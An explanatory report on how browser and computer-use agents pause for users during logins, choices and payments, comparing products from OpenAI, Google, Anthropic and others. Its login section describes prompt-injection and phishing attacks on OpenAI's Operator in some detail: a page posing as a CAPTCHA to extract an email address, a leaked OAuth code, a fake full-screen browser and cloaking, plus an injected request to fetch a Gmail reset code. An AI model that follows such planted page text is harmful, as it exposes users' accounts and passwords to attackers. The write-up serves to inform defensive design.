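# How computer-use and browser agents hand control back to users mid-task

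## What does it mean for an agent to hand back control?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software much as a person does, by looking at the screen and using the keyboard and mouse. A browser agent does the same but only inside a web browser. People give these agents tasks such as filling in a form, comparing prices or booking a train. The agent can do most of the clicking alone, but it needs the user for some steps, such as entering a password, choosing between two options that fit the request equally well, or approving a payment. A handoff is any point at which the agent stops and leaves the next move to the user.

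Companies and researchers use overlapping terms for different kinds of handoffs. Understanding how the agent works between handoffs makes the kinds easier to tell apart.

### The agent loop

In its developer documentation, as of December 2026, Google divides the work into four steps. The developer's program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model replies with a proposed action, such as a click at certain coordinates, and a short note explaining the action's purpose. The program carries out the action. It then sends the model a new screenshot, and the process repeats from the second step until the task ends.

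Anthropic's guide for developers, *Computer use tool*, calls the part that repeats without user input the "agent loop." The model writes requests rather than operating the computer itself, and a separate program under the developer's control moves the mouse. Most handoffs happen after the model makes a request and before the program carries it out.

The model can work from pictures of the page, its text, or both. OpenAI's current guide gives developers three options: screenshots with mouse and keyboard actions, page text with a list of the page's controls, or code that the model writes to operate the browser. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) uses both a screenshot and the page's accessibility tree, a structured description of its buttons, links and text that screen readers also use.

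Guo and colleagues also define the loop formally and include the person in it. At step *t*, the observation *o_t* consists of the screenshot and the accessibility tree. The next action *a_t* depends on that observation and on everything that has happened so far. The agent proposes the action by default, and a yes-or-no variable *y_t* records whether the human intervenes at that step. An intervention, a stretch of the task in which the user acts, is therefore part of the loop, and the user's actions enter the same history as the agent's.

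A pause can come from the model itself, which may return a question instead of an action. Google's documentation includes a sample function for this, `yield_to_user`, and the model has to give a reason with each call. A pause can also come from a safety check on the proposed action. Google's system can label an action as allowed, blocked or in need of confirmation, and if confirmation is needed, the program must ask the user before continuing. Finally, the developer can write rules that stop the program regardless of what the model proposes. OpenAI insists on such rules in its integration recipes because "the model's request to act is not user permission."

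Anthropic's models often return several actions at once, such as a click in a search box, some typing and a screenshot. If the program consulted the user only once per reply, a purchase later in the batch could go through before anyone saw it. Anthropic therefore tells developers to make any human check before each action, and OpenAI tells them to stop a batch before the first action that needs confirmation. Code is harder still to check because one script can perform many actions, so OpenAI wants the permission check inside the functions that the script calls.

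### Four things the agent may need from the user

In the lightest handoff, the agent asks a question, the user supplies a fact or a preference, and the agent does the rest. In a confirmation, the user approves or rejects a specific action before the agent carries it out. In a takeover, the user operates the browser or program directly. Returning control to the agent afterwards is called the handback. Sometimes there is no handback, and the user finishes the task alone because the agent cannot continue or the user would rather it didn't.

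Questions, confirmations and takeovers require different amounts of effort from the user. A question may take a few seconds to answer from a phone. To confirm an action, the user has to judge work that someone else prepared. A takeover puts the user on a page they may never have seen, halfway through a form. *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on agents that run in the background, similarly argues that clarifications, requests for decisions and unsolicited suggestions each make different demands on attention.

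In both confirmation and takeover, the agent stops before a sensitive step, but the agent performs the step after a confirmation, while the user performs it in a takeover. OpenAI's guidance requires the user to perform only a few steps, including the last step of changing a password and getting past a browser's security warning. A much longer list of actions requires only the user's confirmation at the moment of action, including deleting data, sending messages and solving CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that sites use to keep out automated visitors). OpenAI uses "hand-off" only for the steps the user must perform, but a wider sense that includes questions and confirmations is more useful for comparing products.

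The categories can also vary within a single company's documentation. Google's list of safety policies has the user take over for cookie consent banners, but a sample instruction further down the same documentation has the agent ask the user for confirmation before accepting them. Developers would build different handoffs depending on which passage they followed.

Guo and colleagues provide some evidence on users who finish tasks alone. They had 20 people each do 20 web tasks with an open-source agent, half of them standard tasks and half of the participant's own choosing, and recorded the screens and actions in all 400 runs. For each person they computed a handback rate, the share of interventions after which the agent took at least one more action. They then sorted the participants into four groups by this rate and by how often, how much and how late they intervened. One group intervened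 rarely and late, and tended to keep control and complete the task themselves, while another intervened earlier and consistently gave control back.

The study had only twenty people across four groups, so it is better evidence that such users exist than of how common they are. If a person takes over for the last click, the agent has nothing left to do, and the intervention counts as one without a handback. People who intervene late will score low partly for that reason.

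OpenAI's "watch mode" falls just outside the definition. It required the user to supervise while the agent worked on a sensitive site, such as an email account, but the agent kept acting instead of leaving the next move to the user.

### Who starts the handoff

In the cases described so far, the agent or the program around it usually stops the task, but users also step in unasked. Participants in Guo and colleagues' study did so when the agent clicked the wrong thing, repeated the same steps, ignored a condition such as a price limit, or struggled with a dropdown menu. Some stopped it before it made a mistake, because an earlier attempt had gone wrong and they feared an error they could not undo.

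*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems, from coding tools to browser agents, and groups recurring features of their interfaces into six design patterns that a regulator could require. One pattern, control transfer, consists of interruption and takeover. Interruption lets the user pause or stop the agent at any point. Takeover lets the user operate the task environment directly or do particular steps of the agent's plan.

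The systems put these controls in different places. In Operator, OpenAI's early browser agent, the user took control by hovering over the agent's browser window. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, had the option in a menu. In the research system Orca, the user hovers over the agent's cursor, and in Cocoa, an agent for scientific research, a switch assigns each step of the plan to the person or the agent. Feng and colleagues value such controls because the user can take back control without waiting for the agent to ask for help, which an agent that has misread the task may not do.

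Feng and colleagues also ask what should happen to an action already under way when the user stops the agent. The system could abort it at once, let the current step finish, or try to roll it back. They leave the choice open, and no single rule would suit every step. If the agent is halfway through typing a passenger's name, aborting leaves a broken entry, while finishing takes another second and does no harm. If it has just clicked "Pay", the browser has already sent the request, and stopping the agent does not recall it.

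*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, treats control as one capacity that the user has at three moments, by limiting what the agent will do beforehand, stopping it while it acts, and reversing the action afterwards. Rollback works only if the designers of an operation kept what is needed to reverse it. For example, an undo button in the agent's interface cannot refund a non-refundable ticket. In the cases behind the taxonomy, people who regained control generally did so from outside the interaction, through a second device, an administrator or, in one case, police who entered an apartment.

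Whatever the system does with the unfinished action, it has to tell the model the outcome. Anthropic's format does this in a similar case, when one action in a batch fails. The program skips the remaining actions and returns a message for each one stating that it did not run, and the model then makes a new plan. When a user declines a request, OpenAI instructs developers to tell the model what did and did not run before it continues.

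### Booking a train ticket

Suppose a traveller tells a browser agent to book a seat from Leeds to London on Friday morning for under £80. The agent finds the operator's website and starts booking, and in one plausible design it stops three times.

| Where the agent stops | What the traveller does | Kind of handoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sign-in page | Types the password in the browser, then returns control | Takeover, followed by a handback |
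| Two fares that both fit: £52 for one fixed train, £74 with refunds | Says which one to buy | Question |
| The payment page, complete except for the last click | Checks the details and approves; the agent clicks "Pay" | Confirmation |

The table's labels would differ for other designs, most of all for login. At launch, ChatGPT agent handled login as the table shows. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), which the company has since marked as outdated, told users to log in by taking over the browser. OpenAI's current developer guidance lets the agent log in without asking again if the user's first message explicitly allowed it, in which case there is no handoff. Google's sample instruction has the agent stop and ask permission before logging in to any account.

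The agent is most likely to continue without asking when it chooses the fare. Both tickets satisfy the instruction as written, so it could pick the cheaper one and carry on. If the traveller wanted the refundable fare and happens to be watching, they have to interrupt because the agent didn't ask. Participants in Guo and colleagues' study described this pattern, saying they often left out a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, and noticed only when they saw the agent going against it. Asking about everything wouldn't solve the problem because, as Jin and colleagues point out, it shifts the work of interpretation back to the user.

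For the payment page, the table follows Google's sample instruction, in which the agent enters everything first and asks for confirmation just before the irreversible click. This is simple with a saved card. If the agent has to type the card number, OpenAI's rules require it to ask before typing, because they treat entering sensitive data into a form as transmitting it. If the traveller chooses to press "Pay" instead, the step is a takeover. If the traveller then closes the agent and downloads the ticket, the task ends without a handback.

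### The 1999 principles

The choice between acting and asking is older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out twelve principles for mixed-initiative systems, in which person and program can each take the lead. Several carry over directly to browser agents. A program should use dialogue to settle important uncertainties, while taking into account that it may bother the user needlessly. The user should be able to start or stop the automation easily. The program should also keep recent exchanges in memory so that both sides can refer back to them.

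Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment.

The rule behind the choice compares expected values. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. Let *g* be how much better acting is than not acting if the user does want it, and *h* how much worse it is if the user does not. Acting is the better bet when *p* × *g* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *h*, which puts the threshold at

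*p\** = *h* / (*g* + *h*).

If buying the wrong ticket is nine times as bad as buying the right one is good, the agent should act only when it is more than 90% sure. Horvitz adds the option of asking the user. An unwanted question usually does less damage than an unwanted action, but asking before a wanted action is slightly wasteful. This typically produces two confidence thresholds. The agent does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

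A browser agent in the middle of a booking mostly chooses between acting and asking, because the user has already asked for the work and doing nothing is seldom useful. It faces this choice at every step, with values of *h* that range from almost nothing for a scroll to the price of a ticket. LookOut's mistakes were less serious, since the user could edit or dismiss a wrong appointment.

### What a handoff has to get right

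First, a handoff must come at the right step. Guo and colleagues describe current agents as sometimes going past critical decisions and sometimes asking for needless confirmation. OpenAI advises finishing all the safe work and asking the user just before the risky action.

An agent handing back control must also restore the user's understanding of the task. Someone returning from other work has not seen the pages the agent visited, much as a driver may not have been watching the road when an automated car issues a takeover request. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of computer-use agents with blind participants, one person wanted the agent to say "where I am, what options are available, and what I should do next." A user taking over a paused booking needs the same information, whether or not they can see the screen.

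When the agent resumes, it has to account for anything that changed while it waited. The user may have changed the date, or the site may have ended the session or sold the seat. Google's sample instruction has the agent get the latest screen after a confirmation before it does anything else. OpenAI's sample code rechecks the button's position at the moment of the click, in case the page has changed since the approval.

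## How do agents handle logins without seeing the password?

Users should not type a password into the chat, because the model reads it, the company may keep it with the rest of the conversation, and a malicious web page might later trick the model into repeating it. Typing it into the sign-in page is better because the model works from screenshots, and most sites mask passwords with dots. But usernames and security codes usually appear in plain text, so the model can still read them.

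Designers therefore try to keep the model from seeing login details while the user or a password manager enters them. OpenAI has changed its approach several times since January 2025, and for some weeks in 2026 its newest browser agent could not log in to any site.

### Taking over a remote browser (2025)

OpenAI's Operator worked in a browser on a remote computer. According to the launch announcement, *Introducing Operator* (23 January 2025), OpenAI trained Operator to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. The user then typed directly into the remote browser, and OpenAI promised that Operator would not collect or screenshot what they entered.

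ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator in July 2025, kept this arrangement. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, the agent paused when it reached a login and prompted the user to take over. Screenshots stopped while the user was in control, so the agent did not see what the user did. After the user logged in and returned control, the agent tried to continue from where it had stopped.

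The model therefore saw the empty login page before the takeover and the signed-in page after it, while the user saw the live page throughout. The password still passed through a machine that OpenAI ran, because the remote browser had to receive it to submit it to the website. At the launch, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Transforms ChatGPT Into an AI Agent* quoted OpenAI as saying that it did not collect or store data entered during these sessions, but users had to take that on trust.

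The other screenshots stayed in the conversation history until the user deleted the chat, after which OpenAI could take up to 90 days to remove them from its systems. A limited number of staff and contractors could view them to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters and, unless the user had opted out, improve the model.

### Codes and CAPTCHAs

Even an agent that had the password would often need the user to finish logging in. Sites with two-factor authentication also require something like a short code sent to the user's phone, which the agent normally cannot read.

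Agents hand over CAPTCHAs because these test whether a person is present, whereas they hand over passwords to keep them secret. Remote browsers arouse suspicion. Scrunch (2025), a software company that tested Operator in its first days, found that the agent's traffic looked like an ordinary Chrome browser but came from Microsoft's Azure data centres. Cloudflare and Akamai, which filter traffic for many websites, flagged some of these requests as automated, which usually led to a CAPTCHA that the user had to take over and solve. OpenAI had trained the model to ask the user to do this, which made asking likely but did not guarantee it. BGR's *Watch ChatGPT's Operator AI Agent Solve A CAPTCHA Like A Human*, from the same month, describes a user's video of the agent dealing with an image puzzle itself.

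Websites can now spare users some of these interruptions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's cloud browser allowlisting* explains how a site can recognise OpenAI's current browser agent by a digital signature on its requests and let it through. The signature identifies the agent but not the user, so it does not replace the login.

### The sign-in form of August 2026

OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and sends its users to ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks launched on 9 July 2026. Work has a "cloud browser", which again runs on a remote computer and keeps going after the user closes their own browser. According to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, this browser could open only public pages. It did not accept credentials, use password managers or sign in to websites. If a site required a login, the task stopped, and ChatGPT could return the page for the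 user to look at. This fully protected the password because the user never entered it, but it also ruled out any job that needed an account.

On 25 August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company added logins for subscribers on its Plus and Pro plans. It has also rewritten the help page. In the current version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent pauses at a supported sign-in page and the user gets a separate form, instead of control of the whole browser. The steps look like this:

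| Step | The user | The model doing the task | OpenAI's other systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent reaches a sign-in page | Sees that the task has paused | Has seen the empty page | A review model checks the request, and where the details will go, for signs of phishing |
| The form appears | Can check the site's address and a preview of the form, or open the live page | Waits | Present the form |
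| The user submits the form | Types the username and password, and a security code if the site wants one | Does not see the username or password | The remote browser receives them and signs in; OpenAI says it does not store them |
| The website accepts the login | Can follow progress in the chat | Works in the signed-in account | The remote browser keeps the session for later tasks |

A form is easier to use on a phone than a small picture of a desktop browser, and OpenAI's release note says that password managers work with the form. OpenAI also tells users that they may have to enter a security code, but it lists only the username and password as things the model cannot see. This omission probably matters little, because a code is normally useless once the site has accepted it.

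Users can still take over the browser, either when ChatGPT gets stuck and asks them to or by requesting a link to the live browser at any time. OpenAI does not repeat here its 2025 assurance that screenshots stop during a takeover, so a user who types a password this way has less to rely on than one who uses the form. OpenAI tells users to enter credentials through the sign-in flow.

Some logins still require the user to take over the browser. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, written a day after the release, describes one reviewer's attempts. On an iPhone, the login form appeared for a site with a simple username and password, and the agent then answered questions from the account. Apple's dashboard for affiliate links had a CAPTCHA, so the reviewer had to take over the browser and got in after solving several puzzles. On a Mac, none of the attempts worked.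 Some sites blocked the login, and at other times the agent asked the reviewer to take over, but the interface had frozen or the login panel didn't appear. One person had these problems in the feature's first two days, and OpenAI may have fixed them since.

ChatGPT's desktop app has a built-in browser that runs on the user's own computer, and the user signs in there directly, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. If the user is already signed in to a site in Chrome, the app may suggest using Chrome through an extension instead, so the agent doesn't need to log in.

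### Password managers in Chrome

Google's auto browse, the browser agent built into Chrome, also runs in the user's own browser. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, it can reach every site where the user is already signed in.

If the agent reaches a login, it asks the user for permission to use Google Password Manager. Once the user agrees, the password manager signs in without sharing the password with Gemini, Google's model. The agent can then sign in to that site automatically until the user removes it from the list headed "Gemini can sign in for you". The user therefore only has to confirm the sign-in, and may not have to do so on later visits. Google's launch post, *The new era of browsing*, presents this as a way to handle tasks "even if a sign-in is required."

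The user sees the permission request and the real page in their own browser. The model sees the page before and after the login. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), a post from Chrome's security team, says in slightly narrower wording than the help page that the model has no "direct access" to stored passwords. The design keeps the password from the model but does not change the user's trust in Google's storage, because the user has already saved the password in a Google product.

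For a site with no saved password, the user can click "Take over task", log in and click "Give back task". Google also asks users to take over some related steps, such as creating an account.

What the user has to do at a login can depend on whether their laptop is open. Gemini Spark, another Google agent, can use auto browse in the local browser, where the password manager is available and the user may only need to click once to give permission. If the user shuts the computer before the task is done, Spark might continue in a remote browser. There, Google says, the task stops at a sign-in page until the user takes over, so the user may have to complete the full login themselves.

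### Live views for developers

Companies that build their own agents can rent remote browsers that a person can take over. Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop* lists multi-factor authentication, CAPTCHAs and single sign-on (one company login for many services) as reasons for a person to take over. The developer's script reaches the login page and gets a link to a live view of that tab. It sends the link to a person, for example by Slack or email, with an instruction such as "Please log in with your GitHub credentials". The script waits while the person opens the link, logs in and selects "Done" or "Failed". It then receives the result and continues in the same browser.

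The script never has to handle the password. But Cloudflare does not promise that the script can't read the page while someone is logging in, and its sample code suggests that it can. In a simpler version without the "Done" button, the script keeps checking the code of GitHub's page until a signed-in user's name appears there. A careless or dishonest developer could presumably have the script read the form fields too, so here the privacy of the password depends on the developer's code as well as on the provider. The link also needs some care because it opens a live browser. By default, it expires after five minutes.

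Browser Use's *Human in the loop* describes a looser arrangement, in which the agent completes one task, the person opens the live browser and does what is needed, and the developer then sends the agent a new task in the same session. In the sample code, the model is idle between the two tasks, so it doesn't need to view the screen. Browser Use suggests this for payments and complicated logins but does not say whether its own systems record the page while the person types.

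### The session outlives the login

After a login, the website gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every request so that the site recognises the user. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*, published the day after OpenAI introduced its form, points out that anyone with this cookie can enter the account without the password or the second factor. A cloud browser stores the cookie on a computer that the user cannot see. The MacStories reviewer found this convenient in one respect, because after logging in to two sites on the iPhone, the reviewer could use both from the Mac, where logging in had failed.

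Hiding the password still offers some protection, because people reuse passwords, and someone who learns one can try it on other sites and come back months later. A session covers one site and eventually expires. But while it lasts, the agent can read whatever the account contains, and the model has to see those pages to do its work. OpenAI warned users of ChatGPT agent that signing in gave it access to data such as emails, files and account settings, and let it act on them. Hiding the password therefore doesn't keep information in the account, such as a bank balance or medical results, from the model.

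The session also carries over into later tasks. Suppose someone signs in to their electricity supplier to compare tariffs, and a week later asks the same agent to find a restaurant. The agent reads a dozen pages by strangers while the supplier's session is still open. Any of those pages could contain a prompt injection, which is text written to steer the agent away from the user's instructions.

*Operating Operator* (Kokatsu, 2025), a set of slides on attacks against OpenAI's agent, describes how a malicious page could obtain a user's email address. Operator kept its session cookies from one task to the next, so it could stay signed in to a user's accounts. Many websites display a small Google sign-in box with the visitor's name and email address. A browser normally prevents the surrounding page from reading that box, but Operator could see the whole screen. Kokatsu built a page that showed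 only the email address from the box and presented it as a CAPTCHA. Operator solved the CAPTCHA, which gave the page the address.

Another attack sought access to an account and, like the previous one, didn't need the user's password. "Sign in with" buttons rely on a protocol called OAuth, which can put a temporary code in the web address during the login. Kokatsu's page had a link that led Operator into such a login, which stopped with the code still visible in the address. When the agent returned, the page claimed that there had been an error and asked it to report the address it had seen.

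Email is the most dangerous account to leave open to an agent, because other sites send their reset codes there. OpenAI's example of a prompt injection was a web page comment that contained instructions for ChatGPT agent to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to a malicious site. An agent with access to a user's email could open accounts that the user had never signed it in to.

The defences against this apply after the login. ChatGPT asks by default before visiting a new website, and asks again before a booking, payment or other step that is hard to undo. Chrome restricts the sites an agent can use during a task. In the design Parker describes, one list covers sites the agent may read and another covers sites where it may also click and type, though the first version had only the second list. A separate model checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It receives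 a description of the action but not the page's content, so text on the page cannot mislead it directly. For the restaurant search, these limits should keep the agent away from the electricity account even though the session is open.

Users can also end the session themselves. Operator had a single button that deleted all browsing data and logged out of every site. In the cloud browser, users can clear data for one site or all sites under Settings > Cloud browser > Browser data. This deletes the browser's copy of the cookie, but if someone has already copied it, that copy may work until the website ends the session, which is why many sites offer a way to sign out of all devices. In Chrome, removing a site from the "Gemini can sign in for you" list withdraws permission for future logins but presumably leaves the user signed in, and auto browse can use that session.

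### Imitated login requests

Phishing means imitating a trusted site so that people type their passwords into it. A takeover makes this somewhat easier because the user did not choose the page or see how the agent got there, and the request to log in comes from a program they trust.

Kokatsu found a way to make Operator show users a fake login page. The agent visits the attacker's page during an ordinary task and clicks on it, which allows the page to fill the whole screen. Browsers show a five-second warning when a page does this, and at first Operator responded by leaving full-screen mode. Kokatsu then had the page show a cookie consent box at the same moment, and Operator dealt with the box instead of the warning. The page could then draw a fake browser, complete with address bar, and Operator worked inside it for the rest of the conversation. If the fake browser showed the login screen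 of a well-known site, a user who took over would see the expected address and page, and any password they entered would go to the attacker.

An attacker could also hide the malicious page from investigators. Operator's browser came with an extension that websites could detect, so the attacker could show that page only to the agent and a harmless one to everyone else. The flaw is listed in the US vulnerability database as NIST's *CVE-2025-7021 Detail* (2025), with a rating from Google of 6.9 out of 10, or medium severity.

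Such an attack would give the attacker the password even if OpenAI kept its promise about screenshots and the model never saw the password.

According to Kokatsu, Operator had at least three checks at the time. One examined screenshots for instructions meant to change the model's behaviour. The others examined the current web address to see whether it was relevant to the task and whether it belonged to a sensitive site. A fake login screen need not contain any instructions for the model. The browser would have reported the attacker's own address, perhaps that of a plausible news site, because the bank's address was only part of a picture.

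The August 2026 form looks better suited to this problem. Its review model checks where the user's details will go, and the user can read the site's address outside the page. If ChatGPT takes that address from the browser's internal record, the form would show the attacker's site and the fake browser would fail, but OpenAI does not say where the address comes from. OpenAI also invites users to inspect the live page before they sign in, which would be unreliable here because the attacker controls that page. It has published no figures on how many fake pages the review model misses, and it concedes that its safeguards do not remove every risk.

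The takeover link may be more vulnerable to phishing than the sign-in request. OpenAI describes a phishing review before a sign-in request but mentions none before a takeover. An attacker might therefore build a login page that the form cannot handle, perhaps by adding a CAPTCHA, so that the agent gets stuck and asks the user to take over.

To guard against scams, Chrome scans for dangerous sites as usual, scans every page for prompt injections while the agent is active, and asks the user to confirm before the agent signs in through the password manager, according to Parker. That request may not appear again on a site the user has already allowed. The password manager itself is probably the best protection against a lookalike site, because password managers generally offer a password only at the address where the user saved it. But a user who sees no password offered may assume the password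 manager has failed, click "Take over task" and type the password.

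## Who completes a payment or another step that is hard to undo?

An agent that is signed in to a shop can often buy something without help, because the shop has the user's card and address on file. The agent's designers decide whether it stops at the checkout or before other steps that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting files. The designs below are ordered from the least freedom for the agent to the most.

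| Design | What the agent does | What the user does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | Never takes the step | Does it without the agent | Purchases in Claude in Chrome, August 2026 |
| Final button | Prepares the step, then hands over the page | Presses "Buy" | Chrome's auto browse at launch, January 2026 |
| Confirmation | Prepares the step, asks, then carries it out | Approves or rejects | ChatGPT Wallet, November 2026 |
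| Limits agreed in advance | Takes any step within the limits | Sets the limits and may check purchases later | Visa's plans for ChatGPT, June 2026 |

One product can use several of these approaches. Operator refused banking transactions, asked before an ordinary purchase, and required the user to watch while it worked in an email account.

### Refusing the step

OpenAI based its rules for Operator on how much harm a task or action could do and how easily someone could reverse it. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), buying shoes was risky enough to need a safeguard, while trading shares was too risky to allow. OpenAI also wanted Operator to refuse banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, and Operator refused in 94% of the cases in a synthetic test set.

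Anthropic is stricter about shopping in Claude in Chrome, its browser extension. As of August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude is not allowed to make purchases, create accounts, handle sensitive card data or permanently delete files and messages. Users can approve every other action themselves, have Claude check its own actions for safety and ask only when needed, or skip approvals altogether. The ban on purchases applies in all three modes. A shopper can presumably still have Claude fill the basket, but then has to do the whole checkout.

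Emails get less protection, since sending one is on neither Anthropic's list of banned actions nor its list of actions that always need permission. In the automatic mode, which is the default in the newer side panel, Claude could therefore send a message without asking if its own check found nothing unsafe. Anthropic advises users to stay close or consider going back to manual approval for work that involves money, messages in their name, or important files.

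### Pressing the button in Chrome

At its launch in January 2026, auto browse left the final click to the user, who had to press the buy button when shopping and the post button when sharing something on social media, according to 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro*. An illustration in Parker's post shows this for a T-shirt order. A side panel shows the steps the agent has taken, a request for the user's help and a "Take over task" button. The shop's page stays open behind the panel, and the user then completes the order as usual.

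Google's own descriptions are less strict. Parker wrote in December 2025 that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase and either get permission or have the user do the step. By August 2026, Google was telling users that Chrome "may ask" them to take over to finalise a payment. For messages, web forms and calendar events, Chrome aims to ask for confirmation. Google also warned that the agent might buy something without permission, or ask the user to take over a step it could normally do itself.

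The cautious wording probably reflects how Chrome recognises a purchase. Chrome checks sites against a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and the agent must ask before opening any on the list. For payments, Chrome seems to rely on a classifier, a model that sorts actions into categories, and Parker concedes that Google is still working on edge cases. A free trial that turns into a paid subscription after a month should be harder to classify than a button labelled "Pay now".

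### How often Operator asked

OpenAI's 2025 tests of Operator give some idea of how reliably a model can recognise such steps. Before adding safeguards, the company ran the model on 100 prompts resembling the requests it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance, eight of which were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and the wrong item in a food order.

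OpenAI's main remedy was to have the model ask before finalising any action with effects in the world, such as a purchase or an email. In a test of 607 tasks from 20 categories of risky action, the model asked, on average, in 92% of the cases that called for confirmation. In May 2025, when it moved Operator to a newer model, o3, OpenAI (2025) trained that model on further examples of when to confirm and when to refuse. On the same test, the average rose to 94%, and the new model asked before every financial transaction.

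These rates measure whether Operator asked for confirmation, but asking prevents a mistake only if the user notices it. If the agent asks before a share *r* of risky actions, and users catch a share *d* of the mistakes they are asked about, confirmations prevent *r* × *d* of the mistakes. OpenAI put the reduction in risk at about 90% without explaining the calculation. With *r* at 0.92, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes to reach that figure. If they caught half, the reduction would be 46%. The estimate seems to assume very attentive users, but people who approve many requests may stop reading them.

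OpenAI published these recall rates without a figure for unnecessary confirmations. Recall alone doesn't show whether a model can tell risky actions from safe ones, because a model that asked before every click would score 100%.

### Watch mode

Operator asked for confirmation when the model recognised a risky step, but the site alone determined whether watch mode turned on. In watch mode, Operator paused when the user became inactive or left the page, and a warning offered two choices, "Keep paused" and "Monitor task". The agent continued only once the user had come back.

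Watch mode could catch mistakes that no confirmation covered, such as the agent opening the wrong message and copying something private from it, but only if the user spotted the error and interrupted the agent in time. It detected only whether the user was present and active, and someone can move the mouse now and then while reading their phone. Perhaps its greatest drawback was that the user could do little else in the meantime, which removes much of the reason for having an agent. OpenAI kept watch mode for the o3 version in May 2025.

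### A label that the developer must act on

Developers who build agents on Google's models have to write the confirmation step themselves. When the safety check labels an action as needing confirmation, the model's reply includes that label in a field called `safety_decision`, according to Google's 2026 documentation. If the user agrees, the developer's program carries out the action and adds a `safety_acknowledgement` to the result it sends back.

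Google's system flags when the user should be asked, but the developer decides what the user sees. The explanation that comes with the label may not help much. Google's example, "Must check check-box", leaves out what the box is for and what the user would be agreeing to. A developer who wants a useful confirmation has to add those details from the page.

The developer also decides whether the user sees anything. Google's sample function prints the explanation and then returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. It is obviously a placeholder, but if a developer copied it unchanged, the program would approve the agent's requests without asking the user. The acknowledgement is a value in the program's reply, so Google presumably cannot tell whether a person gave it.

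Developers can also switch off whole categories of confirmation. In Google's example, the developer of an agent that archives old log files disables the policy on modifying data. Other categories cover financial transactions, messages, new accounts and legal agreements. Google warns that the model may still request a confirmation in a disabled category, so the program has to be able to handle one.

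### Approval as a condition of payment

OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet makes it harder for an agent to skip the confirmation. OpenAI launched it on 13 November 2026 for dots, its personal agents, at first only for adult Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents it as the first wallet that hides card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase.

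With ChatGPT Wallet, the user saves a card once. When the agent reaches a checkout, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and selected card, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes. The card network issues a payment token only after this approval. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the token as a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, with the charge going to the real card behind it. The agent uses the token at the shop's ordinary checkout.

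In Operator, the model could press "Buy" without asking, and in a few per cent of OpenAI's tests it skipped a confirmation. An agent that uses Wallet has no card number to enter until the user approves. But this protects only payments made through Wallet. If the agent is signed in to a shop that has a saved card, it might be able to pay with that card, and the user again relies on the model to ask.

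A fingerprint shows who approved the purchase but not whether they read the details. OpenAI does not specify in its release note whether the token works only for the approved merchant and total. If the price changes after approval, the payment would fail with a token limited in this way, but without that limit the user could pay more than they agreed to.

An approved purchase can still fail. OpenAI tells users to check the merchant's confirmation, because some sites don't support purchases by agents and a shop's fraud checks may decline a legitimate payment. Some companies deliberately refuse agents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform and that United Airlines announced a block on ticket bookings by agents the week ChatGPT Wallet launched. A user who approves a flight booking and stops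 watching may not find out until much later that it failed.

### What a confirmation should show

Operator's five serious mistakes suggest what a confirmation should contain. To catch the wrong date on the medication reminder, the user needed to see the date and time, preferably next to the original instruction. "Shall I save the reminder?" would not have revealed the mistake. For the misdirected email, the confirmation needed to show the full address, since two contacts may share a first name. For the food order it needed to show the exact item, and for the removed labels, the number of emails affected.

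One of OpenAI's published examples of a confirmation falls short of this. A user asked Operator to delete all emails with a certain Gmail label. Operator replied that it had selected them and asked, "I'm about to delete them. Should I proceed?" It did not say how many emails it had selected. OpenAI's description of the accompanying screenshot mentions two selected emails and also a message about a team meeting. Someone who read only the question could not tell whether the meeting message would be deleted too.

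Operator also didn't mention whether the user could get the emails back. Gmail normally keeps deleted messages in the bin for 30 days, so a mistake would have been easy to fix, and the user could have approved fairly casually. Sending an email is harder to undo. If every request looks the same, the user can't tell which ones need a careful look. For a purchase, it would help to know the deadline for free cancellation and the cost of a return.

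Wallet's four items cover the recipient of the money, the amount and the goods. They suit one of OpenAI's examples, buying a sweater, better than another, booking a hotel. For a hotel room, the dates and cancellation terms matter as much as the price. OpenAI doesn't list them separately, though the item description may include them. It doesn't list the delivery address either.

### Approving a summary or looking at the page

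An agent's summary can leave out details the agent didn't notice. Suppose a shop selects the user's old address by default. The agent has no reason to change it, and its summary lists the correct shoes, price and shop but not the address. The wrong address appears only on the checkout page, so a user who approves the purchase from the summary alone will have the parcel sent to their old home.

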